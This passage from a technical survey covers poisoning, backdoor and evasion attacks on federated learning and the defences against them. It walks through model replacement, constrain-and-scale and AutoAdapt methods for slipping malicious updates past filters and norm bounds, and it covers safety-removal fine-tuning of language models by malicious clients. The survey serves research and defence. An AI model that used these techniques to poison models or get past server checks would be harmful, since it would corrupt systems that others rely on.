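*StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) also deals with clients that attack only occasionally, treating the problem as a repeated game. A malicious client multiplies its honest gradient by $1 - 2a$, choosing $a$ anew each round. At $a = 0$ it behaves honestly, at 0.5 it contributes nothing, and at 1 it sends the exact reverse of its gradient. It tries to do as much damage as possible while keeping the server's trust. The server checks whether each client's model performs at least slightly better than the previous shared model on 1,000 of the server's own examples. It gives less weight to clients that fail this test repeatedly over the last five rounds.

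In a small test with ten clients and 50 rounds on MNIST, every method Twarakavi and Nadendla tried stayed near 99% accuracy with up to four malicious clients. With five, the median and the trimmed mean collapsed to 10%, as their theory predicts. StratFL stayed above 99% with seven and collapsed only when a single honest client was left. FLTrust did even better when the share of malicious clients was highest, but Twarakavi and Nadendla set it aside because they consider training on the server's own data unrealistic in most deployments. StratFL also needs server data, though for testing rather than training, and it uses a thousand examples, about ten times as many as FLTrust was designed to use. The attacker in their game could only shrink or reverse its honest gradient. Unlike the attacker in Min-Max, it could not choose a different direction, so the test does not show whether StratFL would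 detect a harmful update that passes the server's check.

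## Backdoors planted by malicious clients

A backdoor hardly changes a model's main-task accuracy, whereas untargeted poisoning lowers it noticeably. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier to label green cars as birds. Only 30 of the tens of thousands of images in CIFAR-10 show green cars, so misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An operator who does not know the trigger would have to guess which of many possible features to test.

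The attacker also has a reason to keep the model accurate, because people only use a model that works. In these experiments, the malicious clients mixed 20 backdoor images into each batch of 64 and labelled the rest correctly, so that the model learned the backdoor along with the normal task.

### Artificial and semantic triggers

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) points out that an artificial trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner of a picture, can work on pictures of any class. However, the attacker must add it to the input when the model is in use. A semantic trigger is a feature of the scene or text itself, such as the colour of a car, a striped wall behind it or the opening words of a sentence.

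Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider semantic triggers strictly more powerful than artificial ones. An artificial trigger adds little because an attacker who can alter the input at the time of use can often fool an unpoisoned model through evasion. They give the example of an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Evasion would require visibly altering hundreds of billboards, whereas a semantic backdoor would work on all of them unaltered. Similarly, a backdoored phone keyboard could suggest a particular brand whenever someone types a certain phrase.

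Image-editing models have made semantic triggers easier to prepare. The attack in *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses such a model to put realistic black sunglasses on people in the training pictures, so the attacker does not need to collect photographs that already contain the trigger.

### Model replacement

Training on mislabelled pictures and sending the resulting update does not achieve much, because the average dilutes it and later rounds erase what is left. Bagdasaryan and colleagues avoided the dilution by enlarging the update. Suppose ten clients with equal weight take part in a round, the shared model is $G$, and the attacker has trained a backdoored model $X$. The malicious client sends $10(X - G)$ instead of $X - G$, and the server computes

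$$G + \frac{1}{10}\Big(10(X-G) + \sum_{i=1}^{9}\Delta_i\Big) = X + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\Delta_i$$

Late in training, the honest updates $\Delta_i$ are small and partly cancel, so the new shared model is almost exactly the attacker's model $X$. Suppose a parameter is 2.0 in the current shared model $G$ and 2.3 in $X$, and the nine honest updates to it add up to 0.1. The server averages all ten updates, so an ordinary malicious update of 0.3 would move the parameter to 2.04. If the attacker multiplies that update by ten, the parameter moves to 2.31.

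The right scaling factor depends on how the server averages. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the server divided the sum of the updates by 100, the total number of clients, so the factor was 100 even though only ten clients took part in each round. One malicious client in one round raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without affecting main-task accuracy. The success rate then declined as honest clients continued to train. Poisoned data alone failed completely in this single-round test.

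With repeated attacks, an attacker who sent false updates from 1% of the CIFAR-10 clients did as well as one who controlled 20% and only falsified data. On a next-word model trained on Reddit posts, with about 80,000 clients, eight malicious clients reached an average attack success rate of 50%. The paper gives two figures for how many clients would be needed to match this with false data alone, 400 in the introduction and 2.5% (about 2,000) in the results. Either way, the experiment supports the conjecture by Avent and colleagues that false updates are more powerful than false data. The image results rest on few examples, since the attack success rate was measured on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three held-out pictures. In the main experiments, no honest client had any pictures with the trigger.

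### How attackers get around a norm bound

Norm bounding shortens any update longer than a set cap, which removes most of the effect of multiplying an update by ten. Suppose the backdoored model lies at distance 1 from the shared model and the cap is also 1. The server cuts the enlarged update from length 10 to length 1, so the average moves only a tenth of the way towards the backdoor. The attacker would need about ten such rounds, and updates from honest clients would undo some of the progress in between.

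The cap is less of an obstacle if the attacker can find a backdoored model close to the current one. At a distance of 0.25, the attacker can still multiply its update by four without exceeding the cap, and one round then covers 40% of the distance. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore added a penalty for unusual updates to the error that the malicious client minimises:

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{anomaly}}$$

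The first term measures mistakes on both ordinary and backdoor examples, and the second measures how suspicious the update would look, for instance by its distance from the shared model. The attacker chooses $\alpha$ to balance the two. The method is called constrain-and-scale.

An attacker can also keep the required change small by choosing inputs that honest clients rarely have. *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020), a response to the norm-bounding paper by Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, takes this approach. In one of its backdoors, the model labels pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Few honest clients hold such pictures, so few updates counteract the false label. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern: their striped-wall backdoor worked better than the one for green cars, and backdoors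 on unusual sentences lasted longer in the next-word model than those on common ones. Such backdoors last longer but have less reach, because users also rarely produce the inputs that trigger them.

### Backdoor lifespan

Most attackers control a client for only part of the training, so it matters how long a backdoor lasts after they stop. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, defined the lifespan of a backdoor as

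$$\ell = \max\{t : \text{ASR}(w_t) > \kappa\}$$

where $t$ counts rounds since the last attack, ASR is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ is a threshold, normally 50%. In words, they define it instead as the first round in which the rate falls below the threshold. The two definitions differ by one round if the rate falls steadily, but they can differ a great deal if it recovers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw such recoveries on CIFAR-10, where the attack success rate dropped soon after the attack and then rose again.

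Backdoors fade because honest clients keep changing the parameters that carry them. If a backdoor depends on raising a parameter that also matters for the main task, any later round may push it back down. Neurotoxin avoids the parameters that honest clients use most. The malicious client finds the small fraction of the shared model's parameters that changed most in the previous round (1% worked well) and trains the backdoor into the rest. This works because a few parameters usually account for most of the length of an honest update. If the attacker excludes too many parameters, the backdoor becomes harder to learn and the advantage disappears.

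Zhang, Panda and colleagues tested the method mainly on a next-word model trained on Reddit posts. The trigger made the model finish a common phrase about a group of people with an insult. One malicious client took part in each attacked round, and the server always used norm bounding with the tightest cap that did not slow normal training.

| Experiment | Rounds attacked | Lifespan, ordinary attack | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
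|---|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger | 80 | 78 | 123 |
| Two-word trigger | 80 | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| Three-word trigger, 100 clients per round | 150 | 56 | 154 |
| Three-word trigger, shorter attack | 40 | 17 | 70 |
| The same with weak noise added by the server | 40 | 13 | 41 |

Neurotoxin's gain over the ordinary attack is largest for the one-word trigger, which honest clients' text overwrites fastest. Noise hurts Neurotoxin more than the ordinary attack, probably because the server adds it to every parameter, including those that honest clients would have left unchanged. In the experiment with 100 clients per round, only 150 of the 300,000 updates were malicious.

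Even 154 rounds of further training would take only between under an hour and about three days at the typical speeds that Avent and colleagues give for phones. But lifespan is measured only in rounds of continued training. If the operator releases a model while the backdoor still works, users keep that version until the next release.

### Triggers optimised to survive

With Neurotoxin, the attacker chooses where in the model to store the backdoor but keeps the trigger fixed. In *A3FL*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) adapt the trigger. They noticed that a trigger optimised on a malicious client's own model could succeed every time on that model but do poorly on the shared model after averaging. Because the attacker cannot predict what the other clients will send, A3FL optimises the trigger for a very unfavourable case, in which the server knows the trigger and trains the model to ignore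 it.

The malicious client simulates this. It starts from the shared model $w$ and trains a copy $w'$ to give the correct label $y$ to pictures $x$ that carry the trigger $\delta$. It then adjusts the trigger so that both models give the attacker's label $\tilde{y}$:

$$\min_\delta \; L(x \oplus \delta,\, \tilde{y};\, w) + \lambda\, L(x \oplus \delta,\, \tilde{y};\, w')$$

Here $L$ is the model's error, $x \oplus \delta$ is the picture with the trigger added, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the simulated future. The two steps alternate, so the trigger is always optimised against a copy of the model that has been trained to resist it. Across 13 defences, Zhang, Jia and colleagues report attack success rates up to ten times those of four earlier attacks. They also report that the backdoor lasts much longer.

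Part of this success may be evasion. The malicious client optimises the trigger on the current shared model before it poisons anything, and a pattern found this way can fool even a clean model to some degree. Testing the final trigger on a model trained without malicious clients would separate the effect of evasion from that of poisoning.

*SPA* (2025) explains the weakness of fixed triggers differently. A coloured square has nothing in common with real birds, so a model that labels it "bird" must learn a separate rule that conflicts with the class's normal features. Updates from honest clients gradually erase that rule. SPA therefore adjusts the trigger until the model represents it much like real members of the target class. Ordinary training on pictures of birds should then do less to remove the backdoor.

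### Does splitting a trigger help?

An attacker who controls several clients can give each one a different part of the trigger. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) introduced this method in *DBA* (distributed backdoor attack). Their image trigger consisted of four short bars. Each of four malicious clients added one bar to its training images, and the attacker later used all four together to activate the backdoor. *DBA* reported that the split trigger was more effective, lasted longer and was harder to detect than a full trigger planted by a single client. Many later attacks built on the idea, and DBA became a standard test for defences.

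Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, argue that the original comparison changed two things at once. The distributed attack split the trigger, but it also used four malicious clients instead of one, so it delivered more poisoned updates. None of the 19 studies of distributed backdoors they examined compared a split trigger with a full trigger used by the same number of malicious clients.

They then ran that comparison with 100 clients, ten of them drawn at random in each round. Across 875 runs, with five random seeds per setting, they compared one malicious client with the full trigger, four malicious clients that each had the full trigger, and four that each had one piece of it. Using several malicious clients instead of one raised the attack success rate in every repetition, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same clients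 changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had the same opportunity for tuning.

On small networks, the split trigger at first did up to 56 points worse than the full trigger, because Lian and colleagues had tuned the amount of local training for the full trigger. More local training closed the gap.

They also repeated DBA's experiment on CIFAR-10, in which malicious clients send enlarged updates one after another. After 100 honest rounds, four clients that each used one piece of the trigger retained 8.5 points more attack success than one client that attacked once, which reproduces the original advantage. But four clients that each used the full trigger retained 22.8 points more than the client that attacked once, and a single client that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of those four. The number of poisoned updates therefore explains the advantage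 better than splitting the trigger does.

Splitting the trigger can still help, depending on where the pieces are. With DBA's bars close together in one corner of the picture, the split trigger was 9.6 points behind the full one after 100 honest rounds on CIFAR-10. With the bars eight pixels apart, it was 3.8 points ahead, and with one bar in each corner, it was 16.6 points ahead. The split trigger was also ahead with the corner layout on a set of German traffic signs, but only by 2.6 points. Lian and colleagues do not know whether the gain comes from the distance between the pieces or their position in the corners. They chose these layouts after seeing the main results, so this finding needs independent replication more than the one about the number of attackers.

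In models trained on pieces of a trigger, the best single piece achieved 86% of the full trigger's success rate in the median case, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. The attacker has in effect planted several triggers, so a server that finds and removes the full trigger might leave a working piece behind. None of 15 papers that used DBA as a test had checked for this. In Lian and colleagues' own repair tests, the pieces disappeared along with the full trigger. However, Neural Cleanse, a repair method that reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, left the split corner trigger with a success rate of 58%, compared with 35% for the full one.

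### Filtering out suspicious clients

A server that sees individual updates can try to find the malicious ones and discard them or reduce their weight. In FoolsGold, by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), the server adds up each client's past updates, measures the angles between these totals, and gives less weight to clients whose totals are nearly parallel. The reason is that malicious clients pursuing the same backdoor tend to push in the same direction, while honest clients with heterogeneous data differ more. The method does not need an honest majority, but it cannot catch an attacker with a single client. It also requires the server to recognise clients from one round to the next, which is often impossible with phones.

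FLAME, by Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2022), relies instead on honest updates forming the largest group. The server clusters the updates by direction, keeps a cluster containing more than half of them, shortens (clips) any that exceed the median length, and adds noise to the average. The clustering removes updates that point in a very different direction, and the clipping and noise are meant to remove the effect of the remaining malicious updates. An attacker who varies its clients' updates to avoid detection by FoolsGold risks detection by FLAME if they differ too much from honest ones.

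Lian and colleagues tested several defences on CIFAR-10 with four malicious clients among 100. The accuracy and acceptance figures below are for the full trigger.

| Defence | Main-task accuracy | Attack success, full trigger | Attack success, split trigger | Malicious updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 84.5% | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5% |
| FLAME | 81.5% | 27.7% | 8.8% | 22% |
| FLTrust | 86.5% | 20.6% | 6.6% | 64% |
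| Clipping with noise | 86.6% | 71.5% | 60.7% | 100% |

The split trigger did worse against every defence, which contradicts the claim that splitting makes an attack stealthier, at least for DBA's original layout. FLTrust accepted most of the malicious updates but still limited the backdoor, because it can give little weight to an update it accepts. FLAME had the lowest accuracy of the four. On the easier MNIST and Fashion-MNIST datasets, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust all kept the attack success rate below 3%.

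Newer filters examine how a model processes inputs, as well as its parameters. *SABRE-FL* (2025) covers federated prompt learning, in which clients leave a large image-and-text model unchanged and train only a short list of numbers that serves as its prompt. A malicious client can plant a backdoor in the prompt by adding learned noise to its images. SABRE-FL filters out such clients with a detector that looks for anomalies in embeddings, the model's internal representations of inputs. The server trains the detector in advance on unrelated data, so it needs neither the clients' images nor their labels. An attacker who knows the detector could try to train the backdoor against it, as attackers have done with earlier filters.

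### Attackers who adapt to the filter

The attackers in the table did not adapt to the defences. Constrain-and-scale lets an attacker adapt, but the attacker has to choose $\alpha$ by trial and error, and it is hard to balance several tests at once with a single number. Krauß, König and colleagues (2024) automated the process in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, with a method called AutoAdapt.

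The malicious clients first train honestly on their own data and record the values that the server's tests would give, such as the distance of each update from the shared model. The lowest and highest values define a range that should look normal. The attacker then solves

$$\min_\Delta L(\Delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_j \le m_j(\Delta) \le b_j \;\text{ for every test } j$$

where $L$ measures errors on ordinary and backdoor examples, $m_j$ is the value of test $j$, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the ends of its normal range. The program gives each limit its own penalty, which grows while the update violates the limit and drops to zero once the update satisfies it. The rest of the time the client trains the backdoor without restriction.

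In the main experiment, the attacker controlled nine of 20 clients, all of which took part in every round, and the data were spread evenly. Krauß and colleagues required each of seven parts of the network to look normal in both angle and distance, which gave 28 limits. AutoAdapt satisfied 26 of them and missed the other two by a negligible amount, while constrain-and-scale left at least one part detectable. The adapted updates passed FoolsGold and a clustering filter, which discarded one honest client instead. Krum and Multi-Krum selected only malicious updates. The resulting shared models had an attack success rate of 100% in the clustering and Krum tests.

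Krauß and colleagues also report a 15-fold speedup, but most of it comes from running the method once instead of trying nine values of $\alpha$. A single run took 15 to 21 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for the older method. The attack results show that these filters can fail in the worst case, against an attacker who controls 45% of the clients and has full knowledge of the tests. An attacker with only one client could not measure the range of normal values in this way.

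*Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) studies an attacker with less information. The attacker knows that the server uses Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours, but never sees an honest client's update. It trains several clean models on its own data with varied settings and uses them as stand-ins for the honest clients. It then trains the backdoor and afterwards moves the update towards the region where the stand-ins lie closest together. Combining the two steps worked less well, because their goals interfered and main-task accuracy repeatedly collapsed.

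In each round of the tests, ten of the 100 clients took part, and three of those ten were malicious. On CIFAR-10 with Krum, the attack reached a final success rate of 100% and main-task accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 76.0% and 71.3% for constrain-and-scale. Krum selected a malicious update in 29 of the 100 rounds, up from nine with constrain-and-scale. Picking one of the ten updates at random would have selected a malicious one in about 30 rounds, so Krum gave no more protection against this attack than random selection. With Multi-Krum, the share of malicious updates that the server accepted rose from 21% to 58%, but the final success rate hardly changed because constrain-and-scale had already reached 99.5%.

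The attack depends on how well the stand-ins match the honest clients. It remained effective when Subramanian and colleagues made the data more heterogeneous, although they expect it to weaken if the attacker's data are unrepresentative. They used a very small network of about 270,000 parameters and compared their method with only two older attacks. They suggest that servers should also check whether a client behaves consistently over time, which again requires the server to recognise the client in later rounds.

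### Personalised models

Some federations give each client its own version of the model, which might remove a backdoor. In *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested six methods of personalisation against four attacks. Personalisation helped considerably when clients kept part of the network private, such as the final layers that turn features into labels. The attacker then cannot directly change the part that would connect the trigger to the wrong label. Methods in which clients shared the whole network and then adjusted it gave no comparable protection.

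Those attacks used fixed triggers. Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed *Bad-PFL* for personalised models and built its trigger from natural features of the target class. A client cannot easily unlearn these features, because its own model relies on them to recognise that class. The attack worked against several personalisation methods, including ones combined with other defences. Keeping layers private therefore helps against simple backdoors but does not stop an attacker who optimises the trigger.

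### Fine-tuning language models

Companies that cannot share their documents or conversations can use federated learning to fine-tune a pretrained language model. Zhang, Panda and colleagues included a 120-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in their 2022 tests of Neurotoxin, which made backdoors last longer in that model too. The model is tiny by current standards, and its task, next-word prediction, is simpler than following instructions.

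*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which malicious clients fine-tune on examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, while honest clients train on ordinary instructions. The attack lowered the rate of safe answers by as much as 70%. Existing defences recovered at most four percentage points, presumably because fine-tuning on harmful conversations produces updates much like those from ordinary conversations.

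Like a backdoor, an attack that removes a model's safety training can go undetected by benchmarks, although it is not a backdoor in the narrow sense because it plants no secret trigger. Benchmarks of ordinary instructions contain few harmful requests, so the model can still score well on them. Ye, Chai and colleagues recovered up to 69 points by having the server generate examples of safe behaviour and fine-tune the finished model on them. This method works with secure aggregation because the server does not need to inspect any client's update. But the server has to know which behaviour to restore, so it could not write examples against a secret trigger phrase. Lian and colleagues list triggers split among clients in federated instruction tuning as an open problem.

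## Evasion with inputs crafted on the shared model

A client can follow the training program in every round and still use its copy of the shared model to attack the other clients afterwards. Aggregation rules and filters cannot detect this, because the client's updates are genuine.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, to raise the model's error. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$ and a model with error $L$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that achieves

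$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change hard to notice. For images, it often caps how much any one pixel value may change, for example at 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

### Following the gradient

Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the parameters. An attacker with the model can compute the gradient with respect to the input instead. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

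$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The attacker moves each feature by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the model's error. Suppose a spam filter uses two features, computes the score $2x_1 - x_2$ and blocks a message if the score is positive. A spam message with features (0.6, 0.9) scores 0.3, so the filter blocks it. The error on this message grows as the score falls, so the attacker lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$. With $\epsilon = 0.15$, the features become (0.45, 1.05), the score is −0.15, and the message gets through.

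The score fell by 0.15 × (2 + 1) = 0.45. In any linear model, the shift is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so tiny changes to many features add up. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers. If each has a weight of size 0.01, changing all of them by 8/255 in the right directions shifts the score by about 0.96. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.02.

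One step is the best possible attack on a linear model, whose gradient is the same everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, so projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

After each step, $\Pi$ brings the input back within the limit. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023) ran both attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that their models had classified correctly. With a limit of about 8/255 for both attacks, a single step left a large vision transformer with 57.2% accuracy and a large convolutional network with 84.8%. Twenty smaller steps left them with 1.2% and 0%.

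An outsider who does not have the model must estimate its gradient. One way is to change one feature at a time and record how the score changes, which takes 3,073 queries for one gradient on a CIFAR-10 picture and only works if the service reports scores. Another is to train a substitute model and hope that adversarial examples made on it also fool the real one. A client in the federation needs neither method because it already has the model.

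### How well examples transfer between clients

In *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022) measured the size of this advantage. They split several datasets unevenly among clients (40 clients for CIFAR-10) and had every client attack every other using ten gradient steps. For comparison, an outside attacker made its examples on a separate federated model trained from a different random start.

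They compared three training methods. Federated averaging gives all clients the same model. In local training, each client learns only from its own data. FedEM produces personalised models by training three shared models, whose predictions each client combines using its own weights. An insider receives the three models but does not know the victim's weights. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

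| Training method | No attack | Insider's examples | Outsider's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Local training | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |

With one shared model, the insider's examples reduced accuracy to zero on CIFAR-10, on CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and on a set of fake news articles. The outsider did almost as well on CIFAR-10 but left 13% accuracy on CelebA and 25% on the news articles. This outsider was strong because it trained its substitute by the same method as the real model and apparently on the same data. An outsider who had to collect similar data would probably do worse.

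Local models resisted best because they had little in common with one another, but on CIFAR-10 they were also wrong most of the time. The news articles were an exception, with 79% accuracy for local training and 61% for the shared model. The comparison is also flawed because Kim and colleagues used the victim's data to measure accuracy without an attack, but altered versions of the attacker's data to measure accuracy under attack. A model trained on few pictures like the attacker's may misclassify them even unaltered, so some of the apparent damage to local and personalised models may come from unfamiliar data.

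Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, tried to explain transfer mathematically. They studied FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that penalises clients for moving far from the shared model during local training, and assumed that each client uses its locally trained version. Two clients start a round with identical parameters, and their models then move apart because their data differ. Let $w_A$ and $w_V$ be the attacker's and the victim's models. Xiong and colleagues measure transfer by the gap

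$$\big| L(w_A;\, x', y) - L(w_V;\, x', y) \big|$$

When the gap is small, an example that causes a large error on the attacker's model also causes one on the victim's, so transfer is strong. The paper derives an upper bound on the gap that grows with the difference between the two clients' shares of each class.

An upper limit can show that clients with similar data are vulnerable to each other, but not that different data protect them. In the experiments, the gap tended to grow with the difference in data, with rank correlations above 0.4 and 0.5 on the two datasets. However, accuracy under attack stayed below 1% for every undefended model, whether the data were evenly spread or heterogeneous. The penalty in FedProx and the short local training probably kept the clients' models too similar for their differences to protect them.

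### Training on adversarial examples

The main defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. The aim is to find parameters $\theta$ that keep the error low even after the worst allowed change:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big]$$

In federated adversarial training, each client uses its current model to make adversarial examples from its own data, trains on a mixture of these and ordinary examples, and sends its update as usual. Kim and colleagues altered half of each client's data. They also combined adversarial training with FedEM in a method called pFedDef. The table gives accuracy without an attack, against an insider, and against an outsider, in that order.

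| Dataset | Federated adversarial training | pFedDef |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80%, 30%, 77% | 66%, 48%, 62% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37%, 7%, 31% | 35%, 16%, 29% |
| CelebA | 78%, 18%, 69% | 78%, 35%, 61% |
| Fake news | 61%, 0%, 61% | 79%, 52%, 53% |

Adversarial training with one shared model almost stopped the outsider on CIFAR-10, raising accuracy under attack from 2% to 77%. It helped much less against an insider, who has the adversarially trained model and can compute new adversarial examples on it. The outsider's substitute model seems to have had no adversarial training, so an outsider who added it might succeed more often.

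The paper's abstract gives pFedDef's gain against insiders as 60%. This is a relative figure for CIFAR-10, where accuracy against insiders rose from 30% to 48%, or 18 percentage points. However, accuracy without an attack fell by 14 points and accuracy against outsiders by 15. On CelebA, the defence almost doubled accuracy against insiders without reducing accuracy when there was no attack.

The method works by making clients' models classify altered inputs differently while they still mostly classify ordinary ones alike. Kim and colleagues measured how far a picture must be shifted in a given direction before a model classifies it differently, and compared this distance between pairs of clients. In the directions that attacks use, the average difference between clients rose from 4.5 with FedEM to 32.7 with pFedDef. In directions towards ordinary pictures of another class, it rose only from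 6.8 to 8.8.

A simpler way to make the models differ is for clients to continue training the adversarially trained shared model on their own data. This raised its resistance to insiders to about the level of pFedDef, although too much extra training lowered ordinary accuracy. Personalisation can also make poisoning harder to stop. Kim and colleagues note that rules such as Krum may not be compatible with FedEM, because the server combines several models at once, and that clients who send greatly enlarged updates might therefore do more damage.

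### The cost on weak devices

Making an adversarial example with ten gradient steps takes about ten times as much computation as training on an ordinary example. If a client makes new adversarial examples from half its data in every epoch, it needs about six times as much computation as ordinary training (1 + 0.5 × 10). A phone that trains only while charging may not finish in time.

Kim and colleagues reduced the computation by making new examples only once every few rounds. They also found that the gains levelled off once clients altered more than 30% of their data or used more than five steps per example. Training at those limits, with new examples every epoch, would take 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary training. FedEM requires still more because it trains three models.

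pFedDef can also shift work from weak devices to stronger ones. Each client reports what share of its data it can afford to alter, and clients with spare capacity alter more than the target share if their data resemble those of the weaker clients. In the tests, some clients could alter up to 70% of their data and the rest none. Sharing the work helped most when few clients had capacity to spare. But Kim and colleagues simulated these limits on cloud graphics processors, so they did not measure time or battery use on real phones. The server also has to trust the capacity that each client reports.

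### Adversarial training with heterogeneous data

Heterogeneous data weaken adversarial training much more than they weaken ordinary training. Xiong and colleagues tested this effect on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), using two networks of different sizes. They also tested their own addition, which splits each image into components by singular value decomposition and learns a weight for each, so that the model can suppress components that attacks exploit. The table gives accuracy under an iterated gradient attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

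| Dataset and network | Even data | Heterogeneous data | Heterogeneous data with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 84.2% | 49.0% | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 80.9% | 47.4% | 56.5% |
| SVHN, VGG11 | 54.1% | 32.9% | 36.3% |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 60.4% | 25.7% | 28.8% |

Without the reweighting, accuracy under attack fell by 21 to 35 points when the data became heterogeneous, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 2 to 11 points. The reweighting recovered between 3 and 9 points. The heterogeneous data may not have caused the whole drop, because clients in those runs also trained for three epochs per round instead of one. The attackers computed their examples on their own local models. This is an easier test than the one by Kim and colleagues, where the insider had the victim's exact model.

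*RobQFL* (2025), a study of federated learning with quantum models, reports an even worse outcome. When each client held examples of only one class, the models trained without adversarial examples did best, so the defence was harmful. A summary measure of robustness on MNIST fell from 0.151 with evenly spread data to 0.077. The paper's explanation is that clients with different classes send conflicting updates, and adversarial examples increase the conflict until the updates largely cancel out. The figures may not apply to ordinary networks, because quantum models differ from them, but the explanation does not depend on quantum computing.

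*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) describes a remedy in which every client adds the same small, evenly mixed dataset to its own data. This raised accuracy both with and without an attack, even when each of ten clients had only one class. The federation must first obtain data it is allowed to share, a difficulty FLTrust also has with its trusted dataset.

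The evidence is mixed. When Kim and colleagues made clients' data more alike, federated adversarial training became less effective against insiders. They compared only two degrees of heterogeneity and split the data differently, so it is unclear which difference between the studies explains the conflicting results.

Adversarial training may also reduce privacy. Queyrut and colleagues cite earlier work in which a malicious server could reconstruct clients' adversarial examples from their updates, because the updates reveal more about inputs that the model misjudges.

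### Hiding the first layers in trusted hardware

Another approach is to give clients a model whose input gradient they cannot compute. *Pelta* (Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni, 2023) proposes doing this with a trusted execution environment on the client's own device. Many phones have one, but it may offer only about 30 MB of memory, while large transformer models often exceed 500 MB, so Pelta hides only the model's first layers there.

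The first layers are enough because of the chain rule. If $u$ is the output of the hidden layers, the gradient the attacker needs is

$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_u L$$

The attacker can still compute the second factor from the visible part of the model, but the first stays in protected memory with the hidden layers' parameters and outputs. If the spam filter computed $u = 2x_1 - x_2$ in protected memory, the attacker would know that lowering $u$ helps but not which feature to lower. Hiding a later layer instead would work less well, because the layers nearest the input would remain visible.

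In the fuller evaluation, Queyrut and colleagues hid 1.34% of the large vision transformer, a portion that took about 15 MB. The model's accuracy under the 20-step attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 1.2% to 99.2%. Against APGD, a stronger attack that adjusts its step size during the attack, accuracy rose from 0% to 90.6%. Convolutional networks benefited less, and ResNet-56 reached only 57.1% against APGD. In such networks, the gradient at the first visible layer still shows roughly which part of the picture matters.

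One important weakness of these attackers was that they replaced the missing factor with a randomly chosen operation that enlarged the visible gradient to the size of the picture, and did not train it to imitate the hidden layers. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train such an imitation. The attacker could also copy the first layers of a public pretrained model, which may closely resemble the hidden ones if the federation started from that model.

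An attacker can also use only the model's outputs, which Pelta does not protect against, and a client can run the model on its own device as often as it likes. Estimating 20 gradients for one CIFAR-10 picture by changing one input value at a time takes about 61,000 runs, or roughly ten minutes at 10 milliseconds each. Larger pictures take longer, but more efficient estimation methods exist. Queyrut and colleagues also assume that nobody can extract secrets from the hardware through side channels such as timing or power use, and they did not measure how much Pelta slows training. Pelta makes attacks harder, but the tests do not show by how much for an attacker who adapts.

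### One member's input can decide a joint prediction

In vertical federated learning, the members hold different information about the same people. A bank may know a customer's income, while a payments company knows what the customer buys. Each member keeps its own part of the model. To assess a customer, each member runs its part on its own data, and a coordinator combines the results into one prediction. No member can compute the prediction alone, so each depends on the others' honesty every time it uses the model.

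*ADI* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) showed that one member can exploit this with adversarial dominating inputs. An ordinary adversarial example changes the answer for one complete input, whereas a dominating input covers only the attacker's features but forces the same answer for almost anything the other members submit. For example, a linear model might add the members' contributions and approve a loan if the total is positive. If the bank's contribution always lies between −3 and 2, the payments company can secure approval for anyone by submitting data that contribute 4. *ADI* proved that such inputs also exist for common vertical neural networks, under assumptions about the distribution of the other members' data.

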